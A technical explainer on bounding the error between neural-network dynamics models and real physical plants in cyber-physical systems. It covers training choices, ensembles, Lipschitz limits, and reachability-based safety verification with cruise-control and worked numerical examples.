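# Learned Dynamics Models in Cyber-Physical Systems: Bounding the Error Between a Neural Network Model and the Real Plant

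## What a plant, a learned model and an error bound are

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software controls a physical process. Examples are drones, chemical reactors and cars that keep their own distance in traffic. To design the software and check that it is safe, engineers have to predict what the machine will do next. Traditionally they use equations of motion. They can also make these predictions with a neural network trained on recordings of the machine, called a learned dynamics model.

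Such a network is always somewhat wrong. A safety proof that relies on it is about the network, and it applies to the machine only if the gap between the two has a known limit, called the error bound. Most of the research on the subject is about showing that an error bound holds for a real machine, which is much harder than stating one.

### Adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at the speed its driver has set and slows it behind slower traffic. People who write verification programs, which try to prove that a control system is safe, have used it as a shared test problem for years. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the version from the latest round of a yearly friendly competition between such programs.

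The state, written x, consists of the position, speed and acceleration of the car in front (the lead car) and of the car with cruise control (the ego car). Every 0.1 seconds, a small neural network receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the ego car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed, and returns a target acceleration for the ego car. This network is the controller, and its output is called the control input, written u, because it goes into the car. The safety rule is that the distance between the cars must never fall below 10 metres plus the distance the ego car travels in 1.4 seconds, a total of 52 metres at 30 m/s.

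The plant, written f, is the physical system as it really behaves: here the cars themselves, with their engines, tyres and brakes, on an actual road. In discrete time f takes the present state and input to the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

In continuous time f gives the rate of change instead:

ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(t))

*Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Johnson, 2018) describes both forms. Even in the continuous form, the controller issues commands at intervals, and each command stays fixed until the next arrives. Sasaki and colleagues convert a rate to a next state with forward Euler integration, which multiplies the rate by the length of the step and adds the result to the present state. For example, a car at 30 m/s that is losing 2 m/s every second will be at 29.8 m/s after 0.1 seconds. The result is slightly off whenever the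 deceleration changes during the step, so the conversion adds its own error.

Nobody can write f down completely, so engineers use an approximation, h, which is a set of equations or a simulator built from them. In the competition's equations, each car's acceleration follows its command with a lag, and a term of 0.0001 times the speed squared represents air drag. The learned dynamics model, g, is a neural network that takes the same inputs as f and produces the same kind of output. The controller, which can be another neural network in the same loop, picks u, and g predicts how the car will respond.

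Writing f(x,u) assumes that x and u together determine what happens next, so the state x has to be chosen carefully. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, model a car brake whose hydraulic unit reacts 0.14 seconds late, so their state includes the nine most recent pressure values. It also includes the friction coefficient between pad and disc, which varies with temperature, running-in and water. Without friction in the state, the same pressure would produce different braking torques on dry and wet discs, and there would be no single f(x,u) for a model to match.

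### The error bound

The model-plant discrepancy at a given state and input is the difference f(x,u) − g(x,u). An error bound is a number ε for which this holds:

for every (x,u) in D, ‖f(x,u) − g(x,u)‖ ≤ ε

D is the trusted domain, the set of states and inputs for which someone asserts the bound. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that turns a list of errors into a single number measuring their overall size.

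The bound must hold for every combination of state and input in D. D usually contains infinitely many combinations, and test drives can cover only a tiny fraction of them. A single combination with an error above ε makes the statement false, even if nobody has found it.

The bound applies only inside D. If D covers commanded accelerations between −3 and 2 m/s², the bound doesn't cover an emergency stop at −8 m/s². Enlarging D can never lower the smallest ε that works, and will often raise it. This favors a small D, but the system has to stay inside it while the controller is running. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), which uses a learned model to put a safety filter around a controller, notes as a caveat to its own guarantee that strong disturbances may push the system out of the region, where the bound no longer applies.

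The norm matters because the state mixes units. If the model is off by 0.3 metres in position and 0.4 m/s in speed, the Euclidean norm (the root of the sum of squares) gives 0.5 and the maximum norm gives 0.4, but both treat metres and metres per second as comparable. Expressing speed in km/h changes the 0.4 to 1.44, although the model is equally accurate. A bound of "ε = 0.5" therefore means little unless the reader knows the norm and how each component was scaled. Giving each component its own bound avoids the problem.

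For a model that predicts the next state, ε is an error per step, and for a model that predicts a rate of change, it is an error per second. An error of 0.5 m/s in speed on each 0.1-second step is equivalent to an error of 5 m/s² in acceleration.

The Lipschitz constant L of a function, which often appears alongside ε, limits how fast the function's output can change as its input changes. If L = 3, two inputs that lie 0.1 apart have outputs at most 0.3 apart. In symbols, ‖g(x,u) − g(x′,u)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖. Like ε, L depends on the region. The drag term 0.0001v² has L = 0.006 for speeds up to 30 m/s and twice that for speeds up to 60 m/s. *SAD-Flower* (2025), a planning method that relies on a learned model, uses ε and L together, as is usual, to limit how far the predicted path can drift from the true one after a given number of steps.

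The reachable set is the set of all states a system can be in at a given time, over every allowed starting state, input and disturbance. For most systems nobody can compute it exactly, so programs compute an over-approximation, a set that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state but may also contain unreachable ones. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it does contain unsafe states, the system may still be safe, because those states may all be unreachable.

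### What people mean by a small error

A report that a learned model has a small error may mean the average error, the probability of a large error or the worst-case error, and these can differ greatly. Suppose a network predicts the ego car's speed 0.1 seconds ahead and is tested on 10,000 recorded steps held out of training. On 9,990 of them, the prediction is off by 0.001 m/s. The other ten come from a single second of hard braking, which was rare in the training data, and on each of these the car is 0.5 m/s faster than predicted.

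The average test error is (9,990 × 0.001 + 10 × 0.5) / 10,000, or about 0.0015 m/s, which looks very good. A bound with a stated probability would be roughly that, on a step from driving like this, the error is at most 0.001 m/s with probability 99.9%. This is smaller than the average, though a careful version would add some allowance for the finite sample. A worst-case bound, the kind in the displayed statement above, has to be at least 0.5 m/s, more than 300 times the average, and could be larger because 0.5 m/s is only the worst error in the recordings.

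Those ten steps are the ones that matter to the driver. If a prediction starts at the beginning of that second and the network is repeatedly fed its own outputs (a rollout), then by the end the real car is going 5 m/s faster than predicted and is about 2.5 metres further along. Under the spacing rule, the extra speed requires another 7 metres of gap. The model has therefore overestimated the safety margin by about 9.5 metres during an emergency stop.

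The guarantee in *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* needs a worst-case error bound over the region, but the paper acknowledges that training supplies only an L² estimate, which is a kind of average. The gap between the average and worst-case errors depends on which states the data came from and how smoothly the error varies between them.

A probabilistic bound falls in between. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026), for instance, trains a network to predict the next state and covers its error with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses errors on held-out data to build a set containing the truth with a chosen probability, called the coverage. Coverage is always a probability over cases from some source. If a new controller brakes harder than the old one, the recorded steps no longer represent how the car will drive, and the 99.9%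 coverage may no longer hold. A worst-case bound would still hold under the new controller, as long as the car stayed inside D.

### Why a proof about the model does not settle safety

Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem while testing the verification tool they introduced in *NNV* on cruise control. In their scenario, the ego car travels at 30 to 30.5 m/s, 59 to 62 metres behind a lead car that suddenly brakes with a command of −5 m/s². They checked whether the spacing rule would hold for the next 5 seconds with each of two plants. The first was linear, with the drag term (which they call friction) set to zero, and the neural controller had been trained on it. The second kept the friction term of 0.0001v².

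On the linear plant the controller was safe when the lead car started at 27 to 30 m/s and unsafe when it started at 24 to 27 m/s. On the plant with friction it was unsafe in all six speed bands tested. These violations were real, not artifacts of over-approximation, because the tool returned "unsafe" only after finding a run that broke the rule among 1,000 random simulations. Tran and colleagues called the result surprising and concluded that controllers trained in simulation may not work on real systems, because a simulation never matches the real system exactly.

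Both of their plants are sets of equations, so neither is strictly f, and neither is a learned model. But the linear one can serve as g and the one with friction as f, and since both are known, the discrepancy can be calculated. The equations differ only in the rate of change of each car's acceleration, by 0.0001v², which is at most 0.093 m/s³ for speeds up to 30.5 m/s. So ε = 0.093 in the maximum norm is a true worst-case bound on that region, and it is small. On its own, the friction term produces a deceleration that settles at about 0.045 m/s², which shifts a car by roughly half a metre in 5 seconds. The ego car started with 6 to 10 metres more distance than the rule required.

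The most likely reason such a small term had such a large effect is that the controller was only just safe on the linear plant, which fits with the unsafe bands starting right below the safe ones. Friction may account for only part of the effect, because it slows the following car as well as the leading one, and because the linear plant also ran in discrete time while the other ran in continuous time. Either way, a sound proof for one plant did not hold for another that was very similar.

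The same kind of failure occurs with learned models. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) takes models trained on data from a plant with a friction coefficient of 1.0 and tests them, unchanged, at lower friction. On 16 unfamiliar layouts, the planner alone was unsafe on 3 at a friction of 0.85 and on 7 at 0.70. With a safety filter added, it was unsafe on 0 at 0.85 and on 1 at 0.70. The sample is small, and the difference at 0.70 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

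Verification tools have improved a lot since 2020. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the leading tool verified 34 of the 50 instances of a nonlinear cruise-control benchmark and refuted the other 16. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) certify the ARCH competition's cruise-control problem, including drag, in half a second. That does not overturn the 2020 verdict, because the scenario is gentler, with the lead car braking at −2 m/s² and starting 79 to 100 metres ahead.

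Faster proofs do not reduce the gap between model and plant. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022) came closest to the situation this report considers in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*. They replaced the cruise-control equations with two neural networks trained on simulation data, kept the same controller, and proved it safe on the original equations and on both learned plants. The reachable sets were largely similar, which is encouraging, but the case study does not bound the discrepancy between the learned plants and the equations, or between either and a real car.

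Akinwande and colleagues' formulation allows for such a bound through a set of perturbations that they add to the equations at every step. Such a set is usually called a disturbance set, written W, and it represents the model's errors. In their cruise-control problem, the set contains only zero.

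## How a neural network is trained to predict a physical system

Engineers have built models of machines from measurements since at least the late 1950s, when the practice got the name system identification. *Deep networks for system identification* (Pillonetto, Aravkin and colleagues, 2023) describes three decisions the engineer must make: which family of models to search, how to fit a model's parameters to the recordings, and how to check the result. If the check fails, the engineer changes an earlier decision. Neural networks are one very flexible family of models.

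According to the same survey, system identification has a long literature on designing experiments, whereas people in deep learning usually start from a dataset that somebody else has already collected. Anyone who wants an error bound needs to design the experiments, because the recordings determine where the model will be accurate.

### Collecting the data

Each training example consists of a state, an input and the state that followed. To get useful examples, engineers excite the plant, meaning they apply inputs varied enough to bring out its different behaviours. A car that cruises at 30 m/s all day produces thousands of nearly identical examples, none with information about hard braking.

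In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) recorded a four-joint robot arm moved by compressed-air muscles through tendons. They collected 2,500 random motions of two seconds each, about 1.4 hours in total. For each motion, they drew a random command every half second, joined the commands with a smooth curve and added noise. They also limited the muscle pressures so that the arm could not hit its joint stops, and slowed the arm whenever a joint moved too fast. These limits protect the robot but also keep certain states out of the data.

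Logging at a fixed rate skews the data further, because fast events are short and produce few samples. In *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026) simulated a system that travels round a loop at varying speed, and about 82% of the samples came from the slow stretches.

Small bookkeeping errors can also make a network's predictions substantially worse. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, rebuilt a published model of a walking robot and found that the released test code fed the network a command that was one step out of date, which raised the one-step error by 55%.

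Before training, engineers set aside some of the data to test the network. Schneider and colleagues set aside whole motions rather than single steps, because neighbouring steps in one motion are almost the same, and testing a network on the neighbours of its training examples makes it seem more accurate than it is.

### Inputs, targets and architecture

A truck's state may contain roll angles of a few hundredths of a radian and tyre forces of thousands of newtons. Engineers therefore normalise each component, usually by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The training loss sums squared errors across components, so the scaling determines which components the network fits well. It also determines how large an error a single bound ε allows in each component.

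Zhang and Negrut (2026), in *Learning the Right Abstraction*, trained a model of an off-road military truck, using a detailed simulator as the plant instead of a real vehicle. On soft soil, the tyre forces varied so much from step to step that they dominated the loss, although most of the variation was noise. Zhang and Negrut reweighted the loss components and switched to a loss that grows linearly, not quadratically, for large errors.

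The next decision is what the network should output. The obvious choice is the next state, but it makes a poor target. During gentle braking a car's speed changes by less than 1% in 0.1 seconds, so a network that simply returned its input would already look accurate. Brunzema and colleagues, like Zhang and Negrut, have the network output the increment instead:

g(x,u) = x + r(x,u)

Here r is the network. If r outputs zero, the model predicts no change, which is a sensible default when steps are short.

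A continuous-time model is trained to predict the state's rate of change, which sensors seldom measure. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024), in *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks*, smoothed the recorded states and differentiated them numerically, so their training targets contained some error.

When engineers have usable equations h, they can train the network on only what the equations get wrong:

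g(x,u) = h(x,u) + r(x,u)

Wei and colleagues did this for a simulated two-jointed arm. They took inertia and gravity from the equations, and the network supplied only the effect of friction. Schneider and colleagues also kept the known physics, but in a different place. Their network outputs the torques that the muscles exert on the joints, and a rigid-body simulator turns the torques into motion. The robot has no torque sensors, so they trained the network on joint positions, using this relation between the two errors:

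position error = Δt² M⁻¹ × torque error

Δt is the length of a step and M is the mass matrix, which describes how the joints' inertias are coupled. Because of this coupling, two torque errors of equal size can produce very different position errors. Training on positions instead of torques calculated from the motion reduced the position error by 6% after one step and by 32% after 500 steps. A purely analytical model of the muscles and tendons, with 37 parameters fitted to the same recordings, was much less accurate.

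Engineers also choose the network's architecture. A feedforward network predicts from a fixed list of numbers and keeps no memory, which is enough if the list contains the full state. If the list leaves something out, such as the pressure inside a muscle, engineers can add measurements from the last few steps. Schneider and colleagues found a large improvement from using two past steps instead of one, and smaller gains from adding more. A recurrent network carries a memory from each step to the next, while a transformer, which Zhang and Negrut used, processes a whole window of past steps at once. In a neural differential equation, the network gives the rate of change and a numerical solver integrates it. Nghiem, Drgoňa and colleagues (2023) warn in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems* that such models may need prohibitive amounts of data if they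 contain no physics.

Including past steps in a model's input makes its error harder to bound. The walking-robot model that Singh rebuilt uses 32 past steps, each with 45 measurements and 12 commands, so a bound would have to cover inputs of 1,824 numbers.

### One-step loss and rollout loss

The standard training objective is the one-step loss. For N recorded examples, it is

J₁ = (1/N) Σ ‖x(t+1) − g(x(t),u(t))‖²

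An optimiser adjusts the network's weights to make J₁ small. Every prediction starts from a recorded state, so the model's errors never affect its later inputs. This is called teacher forcing.

A rollout loss starts from a recorded state too, but then feeds the model its own predictions for K steps. With x̂(t) = x(t) and x̂(t+k+1) = g(x̂(t+k),u(t+k)), it is

J_K = (1/K) Σ αᵏ ‖x(t+k) − x̂(t+k)‖², for k from 1 to K

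averaged over many starting times. The factor α is at most 1 and gives later steps less weight. With K = 1, only the one-step error is left.

The one-step loss and the rollout loss can rank models differently. Suppose two models predict a car's speed by adding an increment to the previous speed. Model A's increment is always 0.01 m/s too high, while model B's alternates between 0.05 m/s too high and 0.05 m/s too low. The one-step loss is 0.0001 for A and 0.0025 for B, so A's loss is 25 times lower. After a 100-step rollout, however, A is wrong by 1 m/s, while B is never wrong by more than 0.05 m/s. A rollout loss over eight steps (with α = 1) is about 0.0026 for A and 0.0013 for B, so it ranks B first.

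The steps in rollout training cannot run in parallel, and the optimiser has to trace the effect of each weight through the whole chain. That calculation can become numerically unstable. When Brunzema and colleagues combined rollouts with the usual logarithmic score, training failed on every chaotic system they tried. Switching to a score that grows only linearly with large errors fixed the problem.

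Both losses are averages over recordings, so neither directly reduces the worst-case error.

### Does rollout training help?

The Robotic World Model is a useful test case because an outside researcher has rebuilt it. In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a recurrent network to predict the motion of a four-legged robot, so that they could train the robot's controller inside the network instead of on the hardware. The network takes 32 past steps as input and trains on rollouts of eight steps, or 0.16 seconds at 50 steps per second. They reported that training on these rollouts works better over long horizons than one-step training.

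Singh rebuilt the model and, before any training, checked that its outputs and gradients exactly matched those of the released code. Only ten 20-second episodes were available, 0.13% of the data used in the original training. Singh split the episodes into five pairs, held out each pair in turn as unseen data, and trained both kinds of model three times per split.

At 368 steps, or about 7.4 seconds, the error of the one-step-trained model was 5.9 times that of the rollout-trained model. The rollout-trained model had the lower error on all ten held-out episodes (p = 0.002). The factor of 5.9 needs some care because the one-step-trained model had broken down by that point. On the two episodes that Singh examined most closely, its error was 3.8, much worse than the 0.94 from always predicting the average state, while the rollout-trained model's error was 0.54.

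For single-step predictions the order reversed, and one-step training had slightly lower error on 300 short windows, as expected of a model trained on that target. The advantage appeared in only six of the ten episodes, so the evidence for it is weak. All of these results come from one robot with one gait on flat ground.

Brunzema and colleagues found the same pattern on recordings from a real balancing robot, using the same network and changing only the loss. At one step, one-step training gave half the squared error of rollout training (0.005 against 0.010). After 100 steps, its median error was 0.37, against 0.03 for rollout training with the same type of score. Rollout training took 3.9 minutes, compared with 1.4 for one-step training.

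Two other robotics teams considered the same choice in 2026 and stayed with one-step training. Schneider and colleagues tried 30-step rollouts on their muscle-driven arm. Training took about 12 hours instead of 25 minutes because the optimiser had to work back through the physics simulator at every step. Longer training rollouts slightly reduced error over 500 steps but increased one-step error, and the team decided that the gain did not justify using them.

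This is compatible with Singh's result. The arm's simulator takes 2-millisecond steps, so 500 steps cover only one second, and much of the prediction comes from the equations of motion. Both factors reduce how far the network's predictions can drift.

Zhang and Negrut trained the network on one-step predictions because they expected gradients through long rollouts to be noisy and unstable. However, they chose the final model by its rollout error rather than its one-step loss. After each pass through the data, they rolled the model out for 10 seconds on held-out episodes, and they kept the version with the lowest error. For the truck, this was the version from pass 51 of 80, although the one-step loss was still falling. In another test, they removed the input that indicates whether the ground is hard or soft. The one-step loss barely changed, but the rollout error on flat ground more than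 doubled.

These results are a reason to check any model on rollouts as long as those it will be used for, whichever loss it was trained with. Rollout training seems most worthwhile when the network has to model all of the dynamics over several seconds.

### Limiting the Lipschitz constant

Ordinary training places no useful limit on how sharply a network's output can change between data points. Engineers can impose one by limiting the Lipschitz constant of each layer, which is the maximum rate at which the layer's output can change with its input. The layers are applied in sequence, so the whole network's constant is at most the product of theirs. For a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix, the constant is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

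*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) limits the network's Lipschitz constant L with the common method, spectral normalisation. After every training update, this method shrinks any weight matrix whose norm exceeds a chosen cap c. With four layers capped at 1.5, and activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers) whose Lipschitz constant is 1, the whole network has L ≤ 1.5⁴, or about 5.1. For a model of the form x + r(x,u), Younger caps the Lipschitz constant of r at c − 1 so that the constant of the sum stays within c. Wei and colleagues build the layers so that any weights respect the limit, which makes the shrinking step unnecessary.

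Constraining the network's Lipschitz constant makes it easier to bound the model's error later. If the plant f has Lipschitz constant L_f and the network g has L_g, the difference f − g has a constant of at most L_f + L_g. An error measured at one point then limits the error at nearby points, and a smaller L_g makes that limit tighter. Wei and colleagues compared a constrained network with an ordinary one on the two-jointed arm. Both had an average squared test error of 0.00268, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.05. The constrained network had a Lipschitz bound of 2.55 and an error bound of 0.83, compared with 15.18 and 4.11 for the ordinary one. The constraint made the error bound about five times tighter without increasing the test error, although even the tighter bound is 16 times the typical error.

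It also depends on knowing L_f, which Wei and colleagues estimated from the data. When they set the cap far below the plant's own constant, the network could no longer fit the data.

The proofs behind some control methods require a limit on how fast the network's output can change. *Neural-ESO* (2026) adds a learned prediction of outside disturbances to a controller, and its stability proof requires this limit on the prediction. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that a single constant for the whole network discards much of what could be known about the network. Limits on the individual activation functions retain more of this information.

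### Adding physics

Nghiem and colleagues describe two ways to put physical knowledge into a network. Engineers can build it into the architecture, as in Hamiltonian networks, whose structure makes them conserve energy whatever their weights are. Or they can add a penalty to the loss:

J = J_data + J_physics

where J_physics grows when the predictions violate a known law. The claimed benefits are lower data requirements, better predictions outside the training data and more trust from the engineers who use the model.

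A physical property built into the architecture holds at every state, including those with no data, so a later error bound can rely on it. A penalty in the training loss only discourages violations at the points where the optimiser evaluated it, and some violation usually remains. Neither one bounds the prediction error, since a model can conserve energy perfectly and still predict the wrong path. Training the network only on what the known equations fail to predict helps more directly, because less of the prediction depends on the network.

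### Ensembles and their disagreement

A trained network outputs a prediction without an estimate of its error. Engineers often estimate the uncertainty with an ensemble. They train several networks from different random starting weights, often with the data in a different order, and measure how much the predictions vary. Schneider and colleagues trained five networks and penalised their controller for entering states where the predictions diverged. Their robot arm returned 96 of 100 table-tennis balls with the penalty and 82 without it. Results on two other tasks were mixed.

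The spread among the networks' predictions measures how far they are from each other, not how far they are from the plant's behavior, so it does not bound the model error. If five networks are trained only on data from dry roads, all five may predict the same short stopping distance on a wet road. Their disagreement would then be close to zero even though their error was large.

A follow-up to the Robotic World Model, by the same team, added an ensemble of five and used its disagreement as a penalty. Singh compared this disagreement, measured as a spread σ, with the model's actual errors. If σ were the right size and the errors followed a bell curve, 68% of errors would fall within one σ. For the released model, 16% did after one step and 4.6% after 100 steps, so the spread was too small from the first step.

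One cause is that, during a rollout, the released code averages the five predictions at each step and feeds the average back to all five members, so the spread at step 100 is still only a one-step spread. When Singh rolled out each member on its own predictions, the share within one σ rose to 33%.

The five members also share one recurrent trunk, which holds 89% of each member's parameters, and differ only in small output layers. Any mistake in the trunk therefore affects all five. Fully separate networks did better in Singh's tests, but their spread was still too small. Some of the error may come from what this type of model cannot represent, and disagreement between members would not reveal it.

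Each member also predicts a σ of its own, meant to represent randomness in the robot's motion. It had collapsed almost to zero. Singh traced this to the loss in the code, which draws a random sample from the predicted bell curve and squares its distance from the truth. For a predicted mean μ and a true value y, the expected loss is

(μ − y)² + σ²

which is always smallest at σ = 0. This does not explain the 4.6%, because the penalty uses only the disagreement between members, but it does mean that the second uncertainty estimate was useless.

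The disagreement still ranked predictions well by error. At 100 steps, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90, where 1 is a perfect ordering. It can therefore identify the least reliable predictions, but not how large their errors are. Rescaling it against held-out data partly fixes this but requires further assumptions.

### Where the low error holds

Training gives a model a low average error on data like the training data, but the error can be much larger on other data. For Zhang and Negrut's truck, a model trained only on hard ground had a position error of 3.8% of the distance travelled after 10 seconds on hard ground, and 194% on soft soil. Testing the model on more held-out episodes from hard ground would not have revealed this.

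The change can be less obvious than a new surface. When Schneider and colleagues weakened the penalty on abrupt commands, the controller became jerkier and its table-tennis score fell from 96 to 54. They attribute the lower score to the smooth motions in their training data, which made the model less realistic for jerky ones. Their arm also changes as its tendons stretch and its parts wear, so they regularly have to collect new data and retrain the network.

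## How a known error bound is used to check safety

Once engineers have an error bound ε over a trusted domain D, the rest of the safety check is mostly computation, because the bound lets them analyze the network, whose weights they can read, instead of the plant.

### Treating the model's error as a disturbance

Let w(t) be the model-plant discrepancy at step t. The key step takes two lines:

x(t+1) = f(x(t),u(t)) = g(x(t),u(t)) + w(t)

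‖w(t)‖ ≤ ε, as long as (x(t),u(t)) is in D

By the definition of the discrepancy and the error bound, the plant's next state lies within ε of the network's prediction. It therefore equals the prediction plus a disturbance from W, the ball of radius ε centred on zero. This holds at every step, so any path the plant takes inside D is also a path of the network with some sequence of disturbances from W. If no such sequence can push the network into an unsafe state, the plant cannot reach one while it stays inside D.

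The plant can still be described as the model plus an error w when a controller is in the loop, because the controller computes the input u from the same state x in both descriptions. The cause of the error doesn't matter either, since w includes error from friction, a worn tyre or a badly trained network.

Treating the error this way over-approximates the plant's behavior. The error at a given state and input is always the same, but the analysis allows any value in W at every step, including the worst one every time. The disturbed network can therefore usually follow paths that the plant never takes.

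### Moving a set of states through the network

There are infinitely many starting states and disturbance sequences, so simulating them one at a time cannot prove safety. A reachability program moves a whole set of states at once:

1. Take a set that contains every allowed starting state. Check that these states, with every input the controller might apply to them, lie inside D.
2. Compute a set that contains g(x,u) for every state and input in the current set.
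3. Enlarge the result by ε in every direction. It now contains every state the plant can reach at the next step.
4. Check whether the enlarged set overlaps the unsafe set. If it does, stop, because the program cannot show that this step is safe.
5. Check that the enlarged set, with its inputs, still lies inside D. If it does, go back to step 2. If not, stop, because the bound no longer applies.

If the sets are boxes (a range for each component of the state), every step except the second is easy. The simplest way to do the second step is interval arithmetic, which replaces each neuron's value with a range. To find the highest value a neuron can receive, it takes the top of the range for each input with a positive weight and the bottom for each input with a negative weight. The final range always contains every output the network can produce, but it can be much too wide because the method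 ignores that neurons share the same input.

A small network can compute |x| as max(x,0) + max(−x,0) for x between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic bounds the sum between 0 and 2. But at most one term is nonzero for any x, so the true range is 0 to 1.

Linear bounds keep track of the shared input. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced the method CROWN to check whether small changes to an input could alter a classifier's answer. For each neuron, CROWN finds one straight line that stays above the activation function and one that stays below it. For max(z,0) with z between −1 and 1, the upper line is (z+1)/2. In the small network this gives

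max(x,0) + max(−x,0) ≤ (x+1)/2 + (−x+1)/2 = 1

The x cancels and the bound is exact. In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and substitutes such lines layer by layer back to the input. The output then lies between two linear functions of the input, and a short formula gives their highest and lowest values over a box.

Using the lines is less accurate than computing exact answers, but much faster. Computing exact answers for networks built from max(z,0) is NP-complete, and according to Zhang and colleagues, an exact tool could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. CROWN handled more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

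The program loses more precision when it repeats the calculation over many steps and puts an axis-aligned box around the result each time. Suppose the model rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees per step. A square turned by 45 degrees needs a box √2 times as wide to contain it. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times its original width.

Programs reduce this growth by carrying linear bounds across steps. *Robust Tracking Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models under Input Perturbations* (Cheng, Hu and Liu, 2024) derives a recursion that bounds the state after k steps in terms of the starting state and all the inputs since. The disturbance in that paper acts on the control input, so it does not represent model error. Programs can also split the starting set into pieces and run each piece separately.

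### A worked example

Take a model with one state and no input:

g(x) = 1.05 · max(x,0)

The state starts between 0.9 and 1.0, and anything at or above 1.3 is unsafe. Because g never decreases as x grows, the program only has to follow the two ends of the interval, and this does not over-approximate the network. At each step it multiplies both ends by 1.05, then subtracts ε = 0.02 from the lower end and adds it to the upper end.

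| Step | Upper end, model alone | Lower end, ε = 0.02 | Upper end, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 0.9000 | 1.0000 |
| 1 | 1.0500 | 0.9250 | 1.0700 |
| 2 | 1.1025 | 0.9513 | 1.1435 |
| 3 | 1.1576 | 0.9788 | 1.2207 |
| 4 | 1.2155 | 1.0078 | 1.3017 |
| 5 | 1.2763 | – | – |
| 6 | 1.3401 | – | – |

The model alone stays safe for five steps. With the error bound, the program can show safety for only three.

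If the plant is exactly 1.05x, it is safe for five steps, but if it is 1.05x + 0.02, it becomes unsafe at step four, when it reaches 1.3017. Both plants are within 0.02 of the model, so a program given only g and ε has to allow for both, however much computing power it has. Proving that the fourth step is safe would require lowering ε to just under 0.0196, and proving the fifth would require lowering it to about 0.0043.

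### Why the set must stay inside D

The example assumed that the bound holds wherever the state goes. Suppose instead that it holds only for x between 0 and 1.1. The set after one step, from 0.925 to 1.07, is inside that range, so the program can compute step two and finds it safe. The set after two steps extends to 1.1435. The error has no known bound between 1.1 and 1.1435, so the program can't compute step three and can verify only two safe steps instead of three.

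The second set is still valid even though part of it lies outside D, because the bound only has to hold at the states the plant leaves from, and all of those were inside D.

The program checks that each reachable set lies in D before using the error bound to compute the next one. This order avoids the circular argument of computing the reachable sets on the assumption that the plant stays in D, then using them as evidence that it does.

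D also restricts the inputs, which is easy to forget when a safety filter overrides the usual controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The model is ẋ = u and the plant is ẋ = −(1+x)u, so the model has the direction of the control backwards. The safe states are those with x ≥ 0. Under a constant negative input, the plant moves away from danger and the measured error stays below some number r. A filter that uses this model with r as its margin will apply a positive input near x = 0, which drives the plant out of the safe set. The model's error there is 2u, which is larger than r, because r was measured on inputs that did not include the one the filter applied.

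### Planning with tightened constraints

A controller can use the same bound while it runs. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, applies only the first input, and then plans again from the new state. Because the model is imperfect, the plant can drift from the plan, so the planner shrinks the safe set by the distance the plant might have drifted. This is called constraint tightening.

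In the worked example, the drift is the difference between the two upper ends in the table, which is 0.02, 0.041, 0.063 and 0.086 for the first four steps. The planner replaces the limit of 1.3 with 1.28, 1.259, 1.237 and 1.214. The model's prediction for step four, 1.2155, is just over the tightened limit of 1.214, so the planner rejects the plan. The result is the same as before, but the planner ran the model only once and did not need sets.

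These margins grow because nothing corrects the drift. Suppose the state also responds to an input, so that the next state is 1.05x + u for positive x, and the controller adds a correction of −0.55 times the gap between the actual and planned states. Each step now halves the gap and adds at most 0.02, so the gap never exceeds 0.04. The planner can use a limit of 1.26 at any planning horizon, but it must reserve 0.022 of its input range for the corrections. Cheng and colleagues describe this method, tube MPC, as the standard approach. They criticise the usual version because it replaces the network with a linear approximation at each step, which often makes the margins too large.

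According to *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2019), a constant disturbance set is the simplest and most common way to represent uncertainty in MPC. Engineers can calculate the margins beforehand, so planning takes no more computation than it would without them. But a single constant can make the controller much too cautious, because the controller must then allow for the worst error in D at every point.

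An ε that varies with the state avoids some of this. Suppose the error in the worked example is at most 0.005 for states below 1.2 and 0.02 above that. The upper end is then 1.055, 1.113, 1.173 and 1.237 after successive steps, and the program can verify four safe steps instead of three.

In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) present a planner that uses an error bound that grows with distance from the training data. A plan through unfamiliar states therefore needs wider margins, and the planner steers towards states where the bound is small. Earlier planners kept the system within a trusted domain close to the training data. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that data is often too scarce for that, and that robots sometimes have to leave the domain for a while. Their bound holds with a stated probability, and they tested the planner on a simulated car and a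 simulated quadcopter.

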